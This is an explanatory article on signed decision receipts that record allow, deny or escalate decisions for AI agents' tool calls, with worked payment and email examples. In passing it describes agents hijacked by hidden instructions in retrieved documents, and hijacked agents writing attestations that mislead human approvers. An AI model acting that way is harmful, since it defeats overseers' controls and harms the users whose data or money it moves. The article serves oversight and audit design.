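# Decision Receipts for AI Agent Authorisation: What the Record Should Hold and Whether It Needs the Agent's Reasoning

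## How an agent's action is authorised and what record it leaves

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as sending an email, querying a database or issuing a payment. A decision receipt is a record, usually signed, of one decision to allow, refuse or escalate an action that an agent proposed. Someone such as an auditor or a customer with a complaint can use the receipt to check afterwards which rules allowed or blocked the action. Most of the formats date from 2026 and are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts are not adopted standards. Each version expires within six months, and details still change between versions.

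### From request to effect

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checking agents' actions before they run, gives an example that covers the whole sequence. A user asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database, and the results include personal data. It then proposes sending an email to an outside address with the subject line "Customer Data".

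At this point nothing has left the company. The model has produced a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool, an operation and its parameters (recipient, subject, body). Normally the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent and calls its tools, would carry out the call. In the kind of system Errico specifies, an authorising component, which may be software or a person, intercepts the call first. It receives the proposed call along with its context: the user's original request, the identities behind the session, the actions the agent has already taken and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

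The component compares all this with a policy. One of Errico's sample rules blocks any email to an address outside the company once the agent has accessed personal data in that session. Reading customer records and sending email are each allowed on their own, so the decision depends on the session's earlier actions, which the email call does not contain.

Errico allows five outcomes. The component can allow the call, deny it, modify it so that it runs with changed parameters, step it up to a person for approval, or defer it because the context is incomplete or contradictory. An enforcement point then applies the decision, in this case by not passing the call to the email tool. Finally, the system writes a signed record of the proposal, the decision and, if the call ran, the result.

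All of this adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a gate of this type that also writes signed records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to produce its output. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Some of the paper's authors built Aegis, and the attacks were a curated set, so the timing result is stronger evidence than the attack result.

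The contents of the record depend partly on where the component sits. A gateway between the agent and its tools has access to each call and its parameters, but to little of the conversation behind them. A component embedded in the agent's own software can read the whole conversation, though a bug or a careless integration may let calls bypass it. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to evade, but it records only low-level operations. For example, it would show a network connection opening without showing that the connection is an email to a partner firm.

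### Reasons, grounds and effect

Discussions of agent records often fail to distinguish between the agent's reasons for proposing an action, the authorising component's grounds for allowing or refusing it, and the action's effect.

In the email example, the agent's reasons could be almost anything. It may have misread the request, or a document it retrieved may have contained hidden instructions to send the data out. The component's grounds are much narrower: the recipient was external, the session had touched personal data, and a rule forbids that combination. The effect was that no email went out. The grounds are complete whatever the agent's reasons were, which Errico considers an advantage because the rule works equally well against a confused agent and a hijacked one.

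The usual evidence for the agent's reasons is the reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. How closely that text matches what drove the model's choice has to be tested by experiment. Reasons and grounds are also not always separate. Errico lists reasoning traces among the context that an embedded component may consult. If the component relies on a trace, that trace becomes part of the grounds of the decision, and a record without it lacks one of the inputs. The same specification describes the model's reasoning as something nobody can inspect or verify, which is hard to reconcile with using it as an input.

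Effects also need separate evidence. Errico distinguishes a tool's output, the value it returns to the agent, from its effect, the change it makes in outside systems. A tool can return "success" for a deletion that sets off further deletions elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore give each party its own record. User-facing systems record what the person asked for and approved, agents record their decisions and actions, and the services they call record outcomes, with a shared identifier linking the three. Under the May 2026 version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a service records the request as it arrived at its own boundary and does not rely on the agent's report of it. An agent's own record may be useful for diagnostics, but an outsider has no reason to accept it as proof.

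A decision also doesn't establish what happened next. An agent may never use a permission it received. A refusal guarantees that nothing happened only if the component that decides also controls the only route to the effect, and B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, insists that every record should disclose whether it does. In an advisory deployment, the tool can act despite a refusal, so a signed "deny" is evidence only of the advice given. B also cautions that matching records from the authorising side and the email service show that the two agree about what happened, but not whether the approval came before the email.

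### Logs, session traces and receipts

An ordinary log is a running list of events that a program writes as it works, and actions trigger many of its entries. The email tool, for example, adds a line when it sends an email. It did not send the refused email, so its log may well have no entry for it. B argues that records of refusals are the ones people most often need but least often keep. Its design records decisions, which exist whether or not an action follows, so it captures refusals and unused permissions that a log of actions cannot.

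A full session trace, by contrast, holds too much. It records the user's request, the database query, the rows returned, the model's text at each step (often including its reasoning trace), the attempted email and the refusal. An engineer needs this detail to debug the agent, but it includes the customer data that the rule was protecting. A reader must also search the trace to find which rule applied, and that may not have been recorded.

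A decision receipt records only the refusal. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a format that names the tool, the verdict and the time, and can add a reason code and a fingerprint of the policy in force. Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in the receipt, while Errico requires the call's parameters and the context the component had gathered.

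### The cryptographic parts

Four techniques recur in nearly all of these formats.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. With SHA-256, the function most of the drafts use, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a record can hold the digest of a long policy document instead of the full text, and a reviewer who later obtains the document can confirm that it is the right one.

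Canonical serialisation fixes one way to write a set of facts, so that the same facts always produce the same digest. Without it, two programs may store the same facts as `{"tool":"email","count":1}` and `{"count": 1, "tool": "email"}`. The bytes differ, so the digests do too. The scheme Farley uses sorts the field names and removes the spaces, so both programs produce `{"count":1,"tool":"email"}`.

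A digital signature ties the record to a key. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone with access to the storage later changes "deny" to "allow" in a signed receipt, the check fails. Passing the check doesn't show that the original record was true, because a signer can sign a false record.

A hash chain protects the order of receipts. Each receipt includes the digest of the one before it, so if an administrator rewrites the second of three, the digest stored in the third no longer matches. Farley computes the digest over the entire previous receipt, including its signature, so even re-signing the same content is detectable. A chain cannot reveal an action that never received a receipt.

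Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking makes sense only if each level includes the protections of those below it, because receipts that are signed but not chained can be deleted individually without leaving a noticeable gap.

### Older roots in access control and audit

The gate in front of an agent's tools descends from the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access a program attempts. The program can neither bypass nor alter it, and it is small enough for people to test thoroughly.

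Later standards separated making a decision from enforcing it. XACML, a policy language first released by the standards body OASIS in February 2003, has a policy decision point that evaluates the rules and a policy enforcement point that requests the decision and applies it. The two terms come from a joint effort of the IETF and an industry group, published in 2001. They correspond to the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" in a 1996 ISO standard. Besides yes or no, XACML's decision point can return "indeterminate" or "not applicable". The model is still in use. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), a committee draft, keeps the model but removes its dependence on the XML data format.

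Control AU-3 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, sets out what an audit record should establish. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* gives typical contents, such as time stamps, network addresses, process identifiers and a success or failure flag. A record of the refused email could include all six items without naming the rule that stopped it, which is the main omission decision receipts try to fix.

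The last component is a tamper-evident log. Nian and colleagues trace their requirements for trustworthy evidence to Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who in 2009 arranged digests in a tree so that an auditor could check a large log without rereading all of it.

### Why agents reopened the question

Conventional software follows code that a programmer wrote, so a reviewer with the source code can usually work out why it made a given call. An agent's calls depend on a model that may respond differently to the same input, and on documents and tool results that an attacker may have written. Agents also make calls far faster than people can review them; Errico mentions hundreds a minute. Farley notes that the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools, has no built-in auditing.

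Delegation makes mistakes harder to trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Even if each company keeps good logs, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund, without something that links the request to each handover and to the final purchase.

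In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed tokens that state what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Nian and colleagues object that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. By May 2026, Kühlewind (2026) had requested an IETF session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* to work towards forming a working group, arguing that existing logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture partial information and lack a common way to connect it.

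Many individual drafts appeared around that proposal. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) has an approver sign one exact action with a key before it runs. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the limits of the agent's authority before the agent starts. Several of these drafts come from small companies, named on the cover pages, and their accounts of what the market lacks may reflect their commercial interests.

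### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing in describing what these records are for. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policy and who or what was responsible for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events, checking them against the policy and assigning responsibility. A company can therefore hire excellent auditors and still have no accountability if its system didn't keep the evidence they need.

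The distinction matters in practice because a check can return a third verdict besides "comply" and "violate". The verdict is "undecidable" when the surviving records fit both. Suppose a policy requires a user's approval before a certain tool runs. If the log format has no field for approvals, no number of log entries will settle whether the agent obeyed. Nian and colleagues prove this in a short proposition. They concede that it is not deep, but it matters considerably for design, because whoever chooses the fields of a record also chooses which rules anyone can later check. The result covers only rules that a machine can test against recorded fields, which excludes a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer".

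Designers disagree about whether the receipt should include the agent's reasoning trace. Some would leave it out, because the proposed action, the policy and the facts relied on are enough to check the decision. Others would record it, because an investigator may need to know why the agent proposed the action. A compromise is to keep the trace but seal it, so that only an authorised reviewer can open it, and only when there is cause.

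## What the receipt should contain, field by field

A payment is a useful test case because a reviewer has to check an amount, a recipient and a date as well as the decision. In this constructed example, an agent in a company's accounts department asks to pay a supplier 48,000 dollars. Version 7 of the company's policy allows supplier payments of up to 50,000 dollars if the company has verified the beneficiary within the last 30 days. The authorising component is a payments gateway that every transfer must pass through to reach the bank. The gateway allows the payment and writes the receipt below. The field names are simplified, and the digests and signature are placeholders.

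```
{
  "receipt_id":   "r-1041",
  "agent":        "payables-agent-3",
  "on_behalf_of": "accounts-clerk-12",
  "action": {
    "tool":            "bank.transfer",
    "beneficiary":     "supplier-2207",
    "amount_cents":    4800000,
    "currency":        "USD",
    "other_arguments": "sha256:<placeholder 1>"
  },
  "decision":     "allow",
  "reason_code":  "SUPPLIER_PAYMENT_WITHIN_LIMIT",
  "policy":       { "version": "7", "digest": "sha256:<placeholder 2>" },
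  "evidence": [{
    "fact":   "supplier-2207 verified",
    "as_of":  "2026-08-28",
    "source": "supplier-register",
    "digest": "sha256:<placeholder 3>"
  }],
  "envelope": {
    "tool":             "bank.transfer",
    "beneficiaries":    ["supplier-2207"],
    "max_amount_cents": 5000000,
    "currency":         "USD",
    "not_before":       "2026-09-14T10:02:00Z",
    "not_after":        "2026-09-14T10:17:00Z",
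    "uses":             1
  },
  "decided_at":    "2026-09-14T10:02:00Z",
  "one_time_code": "sha256:<placeholder 4>",
  "signer":        { "id": "payments-gateway",
                     "enforces": true, "signed": "at decision" },
  "signature":     "<placeholder 5>"
}
```

### The question each field answers

**Who proposed the payment, and for whom?** A reviewer needs both names, because the agent may have misread a proper instruction, or the clerk may have lacked the authority to give it. Errico requires the receipt to identify the person, the service account, the particular agent and the privileges of each. The service account matters when several agents share one login at the bank, because the bank's log then shows only the login. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, give every agent exactly one identifier, which must stay the same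 for as long as that identity lasts. The names can still be wrong. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, warns that they are only the signer's own statement unless an external identity system backs them.

A receipt needs more than two names when one agent hands work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats the whole chain of delegation as the principal, with authority that can only shrink at each step. If the clerk could authorise no more than 45,000 dollars, this payment would exceed the chain's authority even though the policy's general limit is 50,000. A receipt that named only the last agent in the chain would not show this.

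**What did the agent ask to do?** The action field has to be precise enough to compare with what the bank later did. The amount is in whole cents because, as Sahu notes, programs format fractional numbers differently, and any difference in the text would make a valid signature fail. The beneficiary, amount and currency are readable because the decision depends on them. The other arguments, such as the account number and payment reference, appear only as a digest. A real system would strengthen the digest with a random value so that nobody could guess the contents. An auditor who obtains the original call can confirm that it matches the digest.

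**What did the gateway decide, and under which rule?** The receipt should record the decision and a reason code from a fixed list. A reviewer can then count how many payments each rule allowed or blocked, which is hard with free text. The codes have to be specific. Farley's examples include "tier_insufficient", which identifies a particular check, but also "policy_block", which adds almost nothing to "deny".

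The decision field may need more than two values. Tallam adds pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back to the usual allow and deny. If the gateway had modified the call by cutting the payment to 40,000 dollars, the receipt would need both the amount requested and the amount allowed. Errico also permits modification, but the specification's list of receipt contents has a single entry for parameters and does not specify whether to record the requested or the allowed version.

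The receipt should identify the policy text in force by both a version label and a digest. The label lets a reviewer find the policy, but if someone had edited version 7 without renaming it, only the digest would reveal the change. Outsiders can use the digest only if they know how to compute it, so Farley specifies the steps: hash each policy file separately, list the file names with their digests in a fixed order, and hash the list. Hashing the files joined end to end would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same digest as files containing "a" and "bc". An issuer can then publish the policy at a web address that includes the digest.

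**What facts did the decision rely on?** The 30-day condition depends on the date of the last verification, which is not in the request. If the receipt includes that date, a reviewer can count the 17 days from 28 August to 14 September without trusting the gateway's arithmetic. Farley's optional evidence entries also record whether each fact is satisfied, unverified, stale, failed or not applicable.

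However, the gateway writes these entries and could write anything. Farley lets a reviewer count an entry as independent support only if the source signed it with a key that the gateway does not control and that the reviewer obtained elsewhere. Even then, the source has signed only the fact, not the payment decision. Someone could attach the same signed verification to a payment to a different supplier, so the reviewer must check that the verification is for supplier 2207.

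**When did the gateway decide, and who vouches for the record?** The time comes from the gateway's own clock, which is weak evidence if an attacker controls the machine. B also requires the record to state whether the signer signed it at the moment of decision or when somebody later retrieved it. A signature added at retrieval shows only what the database held that day, so it would not reveal an earlier edit. The gateway signs the record, not the agent, because an agent that signed its own permissions could approve itself. The "enforces" entry records that the gateway could stop the transfer.

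The receipt doesn't show whether the bank paid, because the gateway signed it before the transfer and adding a result later would break the signature. It does hold the digest of a one-time code that the gateway created along with the decision. The transfer service won't act without the code and includes the same digest in its own record of the transfer, so a reviewer can match the receipt to that record.

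The code also establishes the order of events, which matching records alone cannot do. As B explains, the code is unpredictable and did not exist before the decision, so it could not have triggered a transfer before then, whatever the clocks show. Farley likewise puts the result in a separate receipt. Errico puts it in the same receipt as the decision, so the record of an allowed action is complete only after the call finishes.

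### Testing a transfer against the envelope

The action field describes what the agent asked for, while the action envelope sets the bounds within which it may use the permission. The transfer service can test the envelope mechanically. If *x* is the amount in dollars, *b* the beneficiary, *t* the time of the transfer and *u* the number of times the agent has already used the permission, a bank transfer is inside the envelope only if all four conditions hold:

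- *x* ≤ 50,000
- *b* is in the permitted set {supplier-2207}
- 10:02 ≤ *t* ≤ 10:17
- *u* < 1

The table applies them to five attempted transfers. Each row assumes an unused permission, except for the repeat.

| Attempted transfer | Amount | Beneficiary | Time | Unused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 to supplier 2207 at 10:04 | yes | yes | yes | yes | goes ahead |
| The same transfer again at 10:09 | yes | yes | yes | no | blocked |
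| 48,000 to supplier 3310 at 10:04 | yes | no | yes | yes | blocked |
| 48,000 to supplier 2207 at 10:30 | yes | yes | no | yes | blocked |
| 49,900 to supplier 2207 at 10:04 | yes | yes | yes | yes | goes ahead |

The last row shows a weakness, since the agent asked for 48,000 dollars but can send 49,900. This happened because the gateway copied the policy's limit into the envelope, and setting the maximum to 48,000 would fix it. Kasselman and colleagues describe a strict version of the same idea, the transaction token, a short-lived credential for passing a request between a service's internal components. It applies to one transaction and becomes unusable if the amount changes. Some slack can still be sensible. If the invoice were in euros, for example, the dollar amount might shift slightly between the decision and the transfer, and an envelope of 48,500 would allow for that.

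The amount and beneficiary tests are range and allowlist checks, both of which Errico requires a policy engine to support. They need only the call and the envelope. The time test also needs a clock, and the use test needs the service to keep a list of used permissions. The service must check and update that list in a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of the transfer arrived together, it could find the permission unused both times and let both through. B makes single use mandatory for one-time codes because one decision could otherwise be used to authorise any number of payments, each of which would look valid on its own.

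An envelope covers only its own permission. An agent could make two separate requests for 48,000 dollars, receive two valid receipts, and send the supplier 96,000. Version 7 of the policy has no daily cap, so both payments would comply. If the company added a cap, the gateway would also have to check the day's running total, and the receipt would need an evidence reference to that total.

### What a reviewer loses when a field is missing

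Suppose version 8 of the policy takes effect on 1 October and lowers the limit to 40,000 dollars. In November an auditor checks the September payment of 48,000 dollars against the current policy and wrongly reports a violation. Version 7 was in force in September, and the payment met both its conditions. If version 8 had instead raised the limit to 60,000 dollars, the auditor would have missed a 55,000-dollar payment that the gateway wrongly allowed in September.

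The rule's name does not show which version applied, because both versions might be called "supplier_payment_limit" and differ only in the amount. Errico's list of required contents includes the name of the policy that matched, but not its version.

Farley's format has an optional policy digest, but the draft requires anyone who checks the digest to compare it with the policy currently in force. That makes sense for a service about to act on a permission, which should know if the rules have changed. For the November auditor, though, a mismatch shows only that the policy has changed since September. The draft should distinguish live use from later review for policy digests, as it already does for old timestamps, where it recommends a 24-hour limit for permissions in use and none for archived receipts.

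Now suppose that the receipt has the policy version but no evidence reference. The company verified supplier 2207 again on 20 October, and its register keeps only the latest date. The auditor knows that the rule required verification within 30 days but cannot tell whether the August check took place, so the verdict is undecidable. With the evidence reference, the auditor would have the August date and could see from the changed digest that the register entry was different at the time. The auditor could not recover the old entry from the digest, so the company also has to keep a copy.

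Leaving out the action's arguments makes it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose the bank's statement shows a payment of 58,000 dollars to supplier 2207, but the receipt shows only that the gateway allowed a call to the transfer tool. The gateway may have approved 58,000 in breach of the policy, or it may have approved 48,000 and something between the gateway and the bank changed the figure. The first would be a fault in the gateway's rules, and the second a fault or an attack further along. A receipt that included the amount would show which happened.

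Farley bans raw tool arguments but offers partial substitutes. One is an optional digest of the tool's input, which would expose the altered amount if somebody kept the original call. The same field can include a preview of the input's first 256 characters, which conflicts with the ban because a short payment call would fit entirely within it. Another optional field identifies the action so that two systems can match their receipts, but its digest covers only the agent, the type of action, the required scope and the time. Two simultaneous calls from one agent for different amounts would therefore have the same digest. Farley also defines a separate receipt for spending, which requires the amount and currency but has no field for the payee and deliberately omits the agent's identity.

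### Refusals and expired permissions

On 15 September the same agent asks to pay 12,000 dollars to supplier 3310, which the company last verified on 20 July, 57 days earlier. The gateway refuses. Its receipt has no envelope or one-time code, because there is nothing to carry out, but it is otherwise as detailed as the first. The main differences are these:

```
"action":      { "tool": "bank.transfer",
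                 "beneficiary": "supplier-3310",
                 "amount_cents": 1200000, ... },
"decision":    "deny",
"reason_code": "BENEFICIARY_CHECK_TOO_OLD",
"evidence":    [{ "fact": "supplier-3310 verified",
                  "as_of": "2026-07-20", ... }]
```

If the supplier complains about late payment, the company can see what went wrong and renew the verification. The date matters as much here as in an approval, because without it a reviewer could not tell a correct refusal from one caused by the gateway misreading the register. Errico requires the receipt for a refusal to include the matching policy and the reason. The specification also describes a test in which the tester sets up a rule that blocks an action, submits that action, and confirms that nothing ran and that a receipt for the refusal exists.

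An agent can also decline to act when no rule stops it. One of Farley's receipt types marks a refusal as either "policy-block" or "agent-refusal". A gateway can record an agent's own refusal only if the agent's software reports it, because no call reaches the gateway.

On 16 September the gateway allows a third payment, of 20,000 dollars, to be made between 09:00 and 09:15. The agent's software crashes at 09:01 and the transfer never goes out. At 09:15 the gateway records that the permission expired unused, with a reference to the original receipt. The company can then release the money it had set aside.

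The bank's log has no record of either payment, and it would look the same if the agent had never requested them. B attributes this gap to where the recording takes place. The gateway made a decision in both cases, but neither decision led to an action that the bank could log.

The expiry record is needed even though the original receipt includes a time window. The window shows when the permission ended but not whether the agent used it first, and a missing transfer record could mean either that no transfer took place or that the record was lost. The gateway, which counts uses, explicitly confirms in the expiry record that there were none.

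B generalises this into a rule that systems should write a record whenever a permission enters a state that someone may later need to reason about. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, lists six such states: evaluated, bound, dispatched, closed, expired and revoked. If the transfer service records when it dispatches a payment, the absence of a later record amounts to a claim by a named party that the payment is still in progress. B concedes that this claim may be wrong, because a stuck transfer and a slow one leave the same records.

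The deadline needs a justification too. A reviewer cannot tell from "09:15" alone whether 15 minutes was reasonable. B therefore recommends that designers state the rule behind a deadline before any work starts. Here the rule might be three times the usual transfer time of five minutes. A rule stated only after a missed deadline could be an excuse. Deadlines that are too short also fill the records with apparent failures. B cites a measurement, reported on a mailing list, in which one deadline cut off about three-quarters of long-running work.

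### How the published formats compare

Kasselman and colleagues, who come from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, call their model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads, has adopted their draft, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption gives it more standing than the individual drafts, but it is still a work in progress. The AIMS column below uses the minimum audit fields in section 11 of the last individual version, from July 2026, and the working group may have changed them since. The Farley column covers the receipt for an access decision in Farley's draft, and "none" means the format has no dedicated field.

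| Field | Errico (AARM) | Farley (Acta) | Sahu | Kasselman and colleagues (AIMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | required | none | optional | required |
| Person or system it acts for | required | none | optional | required if there is one |
| Tool or type of action | required | required | required | required |
| Action's arguments | required | raw values forbidden, digest optional | field required, contents left to the deployment | not listed separately |
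| Action envelope | none | none | none | none |
| Decision | required | required | none | required |
| Reason | required | optional | none | only the risk state that influenced the decision |
| Policy version or digest | none | optional digest | none | none |
| Facts relied on | session context required | optional | none | only the risk state |
| Time | required | required | required | required |
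| Outcome | required | in a separate receipt | success or failure required | only later remediation or revocation |
| Protection against tampering | signature | signature | signature and hash chain | required, method left open |

All four require the time, the tool or type of action, and some protection against tampering, but their other requirements differ. None of them requires the policy version, so a receipt could satisfy any of the four and still leave the November auditor with the wrong limit. This omission is odd in the AIMS draft, which expects policies to have versions and recommends judging compliance by comparing the records with the policy. None has a dedicated field for the action envelope either. The agent's access token may contain some of the bounds, but access tokens are usually short-lived, and an auditor may have only the receipt.

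The formats differ most in how they treat arguments. Errico's includes the full parameters, Farley's bans them, and the other two leave companies a choice. AIMS requires the "action requested", which one company could record as "bank transfer" and another as the complete call. Sahu has a field for structured details but advises companies to fill it with identifiers, counts and digests instead of content, on the grounds that receipts are kept longer and shared more widely than ordinary logs.

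That concern is reasonable, but the receipt should still include the values that a policy tests. The gateway compared the amount with a limit and looked up the beneficiary in a register, so a reviewer needs the amount and the beneficiary to check its work. No rule in version 7 depends on the payment reference or the account number, so a digest is enough for those.

The abstract of Sahu's draft describes a record of an action "under a specific policy decision", but the format has no field for a decision. The first worked example records that a gate assessed a request to publish a software package and found that it needed approval. The second, dated 12 seconds later, records that a user approved it. Neither record identifies the package. The approval and the name of the rule are in an open-ended details field, where another company could label them differently or leave them out.

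Both examples also have "success" set to true, although neither shows that publication took place. The value can only refer to the gate's own step, but a hurried reader could easily think the package was published. A value of "false" would be just as unclear for the supplier payment, since it could mean that the gateway refused the payment or that the bank's system was down.

AIMS leaves the record's format open. Munoz proposes a signed record that would supply all of the AIMS minimum fields and add a digest of the request's body, which ties the record to the request. The digest does not cover the request's web address. If a bank's interface put the amount in the body and the supplier's number in the address, someone could redirect the payment to another supplier without changing the digest. Munoz offers an optional extra signature over the full request to close this gap. The draft dates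 from May 2026, and its stated expiry date, 15 November, has passed.

In Tallam's architecture, a single evidence record links each decision to how the network, identity, endpoint and data controls carried it out. None of the four formats in the table requires this link. For the supplier payment, the record could connect the gateway's approval to the narrow credential that the identity system issued and the one bank connection that the network allowed. If the credential turned out to permit transfers of any size, a reviewer would know that the decision was correct but its enforcement was faulty. In Tallam's tests of the core policy engine, the evidence could be reconstructed in every trial, but the architecture has not yet had a full test with a live agent.

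## Recording a person's approval and delegated authority

Suppose the accounts department's policy also required the financial controller to approve any payment above 25,000 dollars. A reviewer of the 48,000-dollar payment would then have to check both the policy verdict and the controller's approval. Anyone with the policy and the recorded inputs can recompute the verdict that the amount was within the limit and the supplier's verification was recent enough. Nobody can recompute the approval, because it is an event. If the gateway writes "approved by controller" and signs the receipt, the reviewer has to trust that the gateway recorded the approval correctly. Better evidence would be something only the controller could have produced, such as a signature from a key that the gateway does not hold.

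An approval also counts only if the approver had the authority to give it. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise a transaction, requires approvers to have that authority independently of the request. If the clerk approves in the controller's place, the payment is still unauthorised. Approving one payment does not change the agent's standing permissions. Schrock's *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026) therefore uses separate receipts for delegation, policy verdicts and human approval.

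### Signing one exact action

Schrock's authorisation receipt for the EMILIA Protocol records a human approval. In the draft's example, an agent asks to release a $2.4 million wire transfer, and the policy requires two approvers.

1. The approval service writes the transfer as an action object, which includes the transfer's number, the amount, a digest of the beneficiary's account and the agent's name. The SHA-256 digest of this object is the action hash.
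2. For each approver, the service builds a context, which is what the person will sign. It contains the action hash, a digest of the policy, the address of the system that may rely on the approval (the audience), a random value for this approval alone (the nonce) and an expiry time, here 15 minutes later. The approval therefore fails if someone presents it for a different amount, under a changed policy, to another system or the next day.
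3. The approver's device displays the transfer, using the same data that produced the hash. The approver unlocks a key on the device with a fingerprint or PIN and signs the context. The company that operates the approval service does not have this key. Approvers sign refusals too.
4. The second approver signs a separate context. Both contexts share a random value that identifies this attempt, so nobody can combine one person's approval from an abandoned attempt with another's from a later one. The agent cannot be an approver.
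5. The payment system checks everything and marks the authorisation as used, in a single step, so the approvals work only once. The final receipt adds the record of use and proof that a log includes the receipt.

Keeping the key away from the operator achieves little if the operator alone controls the directory of approvers, because the operator could register its own key under the controller's name. Schrock therefore requires the customer's organisation to sign the directory or, if the operator runs the directory, a second party to sign each new entry.

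### What a valid receipt leaves unproved

The draft states that "a receipt is evidence, not authorization". A successful check of the approvals returns only "satisfied", meaning that the evidence meets the chosen requirements. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, must still decide under its current rules. The company may, for example, have frozen payments to the beneficiary since the controller signed.

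Someone who checks a receipt offline cannot learn from it:

- whether the approver's key has since been revoked
- whether another system, with its own list of used approvals, accepted the same one
- whether the approver understood the transfer
- whether the transfer was legal or safe
- whether the money moved

The receipt also links the key only to an identifier, which the directory links to a real person. In the receipt, "committed" means that the payment system used up the approval, not that the bank paid.

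Schrock considers the most serious risk to be a screen that shows one payment while the device produces a valid signature for another. For high-value payments, the draft requires a second display that the operator does not control, but a compromised device could still mislead the approver. The check before execution is new and has one reference implementation, tested on 27 cases from the same code repository, so there is no independent evidence yet that other companies can implement it consistently.

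### The agent's stated reason for escalating

The receipt can include one explanation from the agent, called an initiator attestation, of why it asked for a person's approval. The agent picks one of six reasons: the action is irreversible, the action is too large, the agent is uncertain, the situation is new, the agent lacks authority, or a policy rule requires approval. The agent can also name the rule and add a statement of up to 280 characters. In the wire example, the reason is size, and the statement is "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary."

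The approver's signature covers the attestation, so a reviewer can show that the approver signed a record that included this reason. Schrock treats the reason as the agent's claim, not as proof of its internal state. A reviewer can check some of these claims against other records, for example by comparing the amount with the limit or the beneficiary with past payments. "Uncertain" is much harder to check because it concerns the model's own confidence. The attestation also gives only the agent's reason for escalating, not its reason for proposing to send 2.4 million dollars to this beneficiary.

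An attacker who hijacks the agent can write the statement and use it to persuade the approver. Approvers' devices must therefore show it as plain text labelled as unverified, and policy software must never relax a check because of it. Free text can also leak confidential details into a record that lasts for years, so the draft favours codes and rule names. The attestation is optional, so a reviewer can't infer anything from its absence.

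### Why a click is not a grant

Many agents ask the user to confirm an action. The click usually goes to the harness, not to the system that protects the user's account. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues each permission as a grant. Section 10.7 of the AIMS draft, in which Kasselman and colleagues apply OAuth to agents, states that a confirmation in a local interface is not by itself authorisation and must be bound to a grant from the authorisation server. The working group's version keeps this wording. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to an email that was confirmed with a click but that no grant covered.

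The agent can meet the requirement by having the server send a notification to the user's phone. The user approves on the phone, so the server has its own record and the agent never handles the user's login details. However, AIMS acknowledges that the protocol it recommends for this does not suit an agent that needs approval halfway through a task. IDPro's *Assembly Required* reports that this gap has led to a new draft. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another individual draft, the server can show the user the original prompt during the consent step, and it issues a token once the user confirms.

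A user's reply can supply information without approving an action. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents in which a user who explains why they want to cancel has supplied a fact that the policy needs, but has not yet authorised the cancellation. Software separate from the agent then displays the exact action for the user to confirm. The confirmation covers one execution, and any change to the action requires a new confirmation.

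### Signing limits in advance

In Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol, the user signs a receipt once, before the agent starts. The receipt lists the allowed and forbidden operations, the time window and a digest of the instructions that the company running the agent has given it. The agent's software checks each action against the receipt. If the company changes its instructions after the user signs, the digest no longer matches and the check fails. EMILIA has no equivalent protection, because it deals with individual actions.

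A delegation shows only that an action was within the user's limits, not that the user wanted it. In Nelson's example, a user allows an agent to write to a calendar without expecting it to delete every event. To bring the limits closer to what the user wants, the system can first run the agent in a sandbox with no real access and record what it tries to use. The user then approves a summary. A trial run can miss actions that the agent takes only in unusual circumstances. If the agent later needs something outside the limits, it can ask the user to sign a "micro-receipt" for that action.

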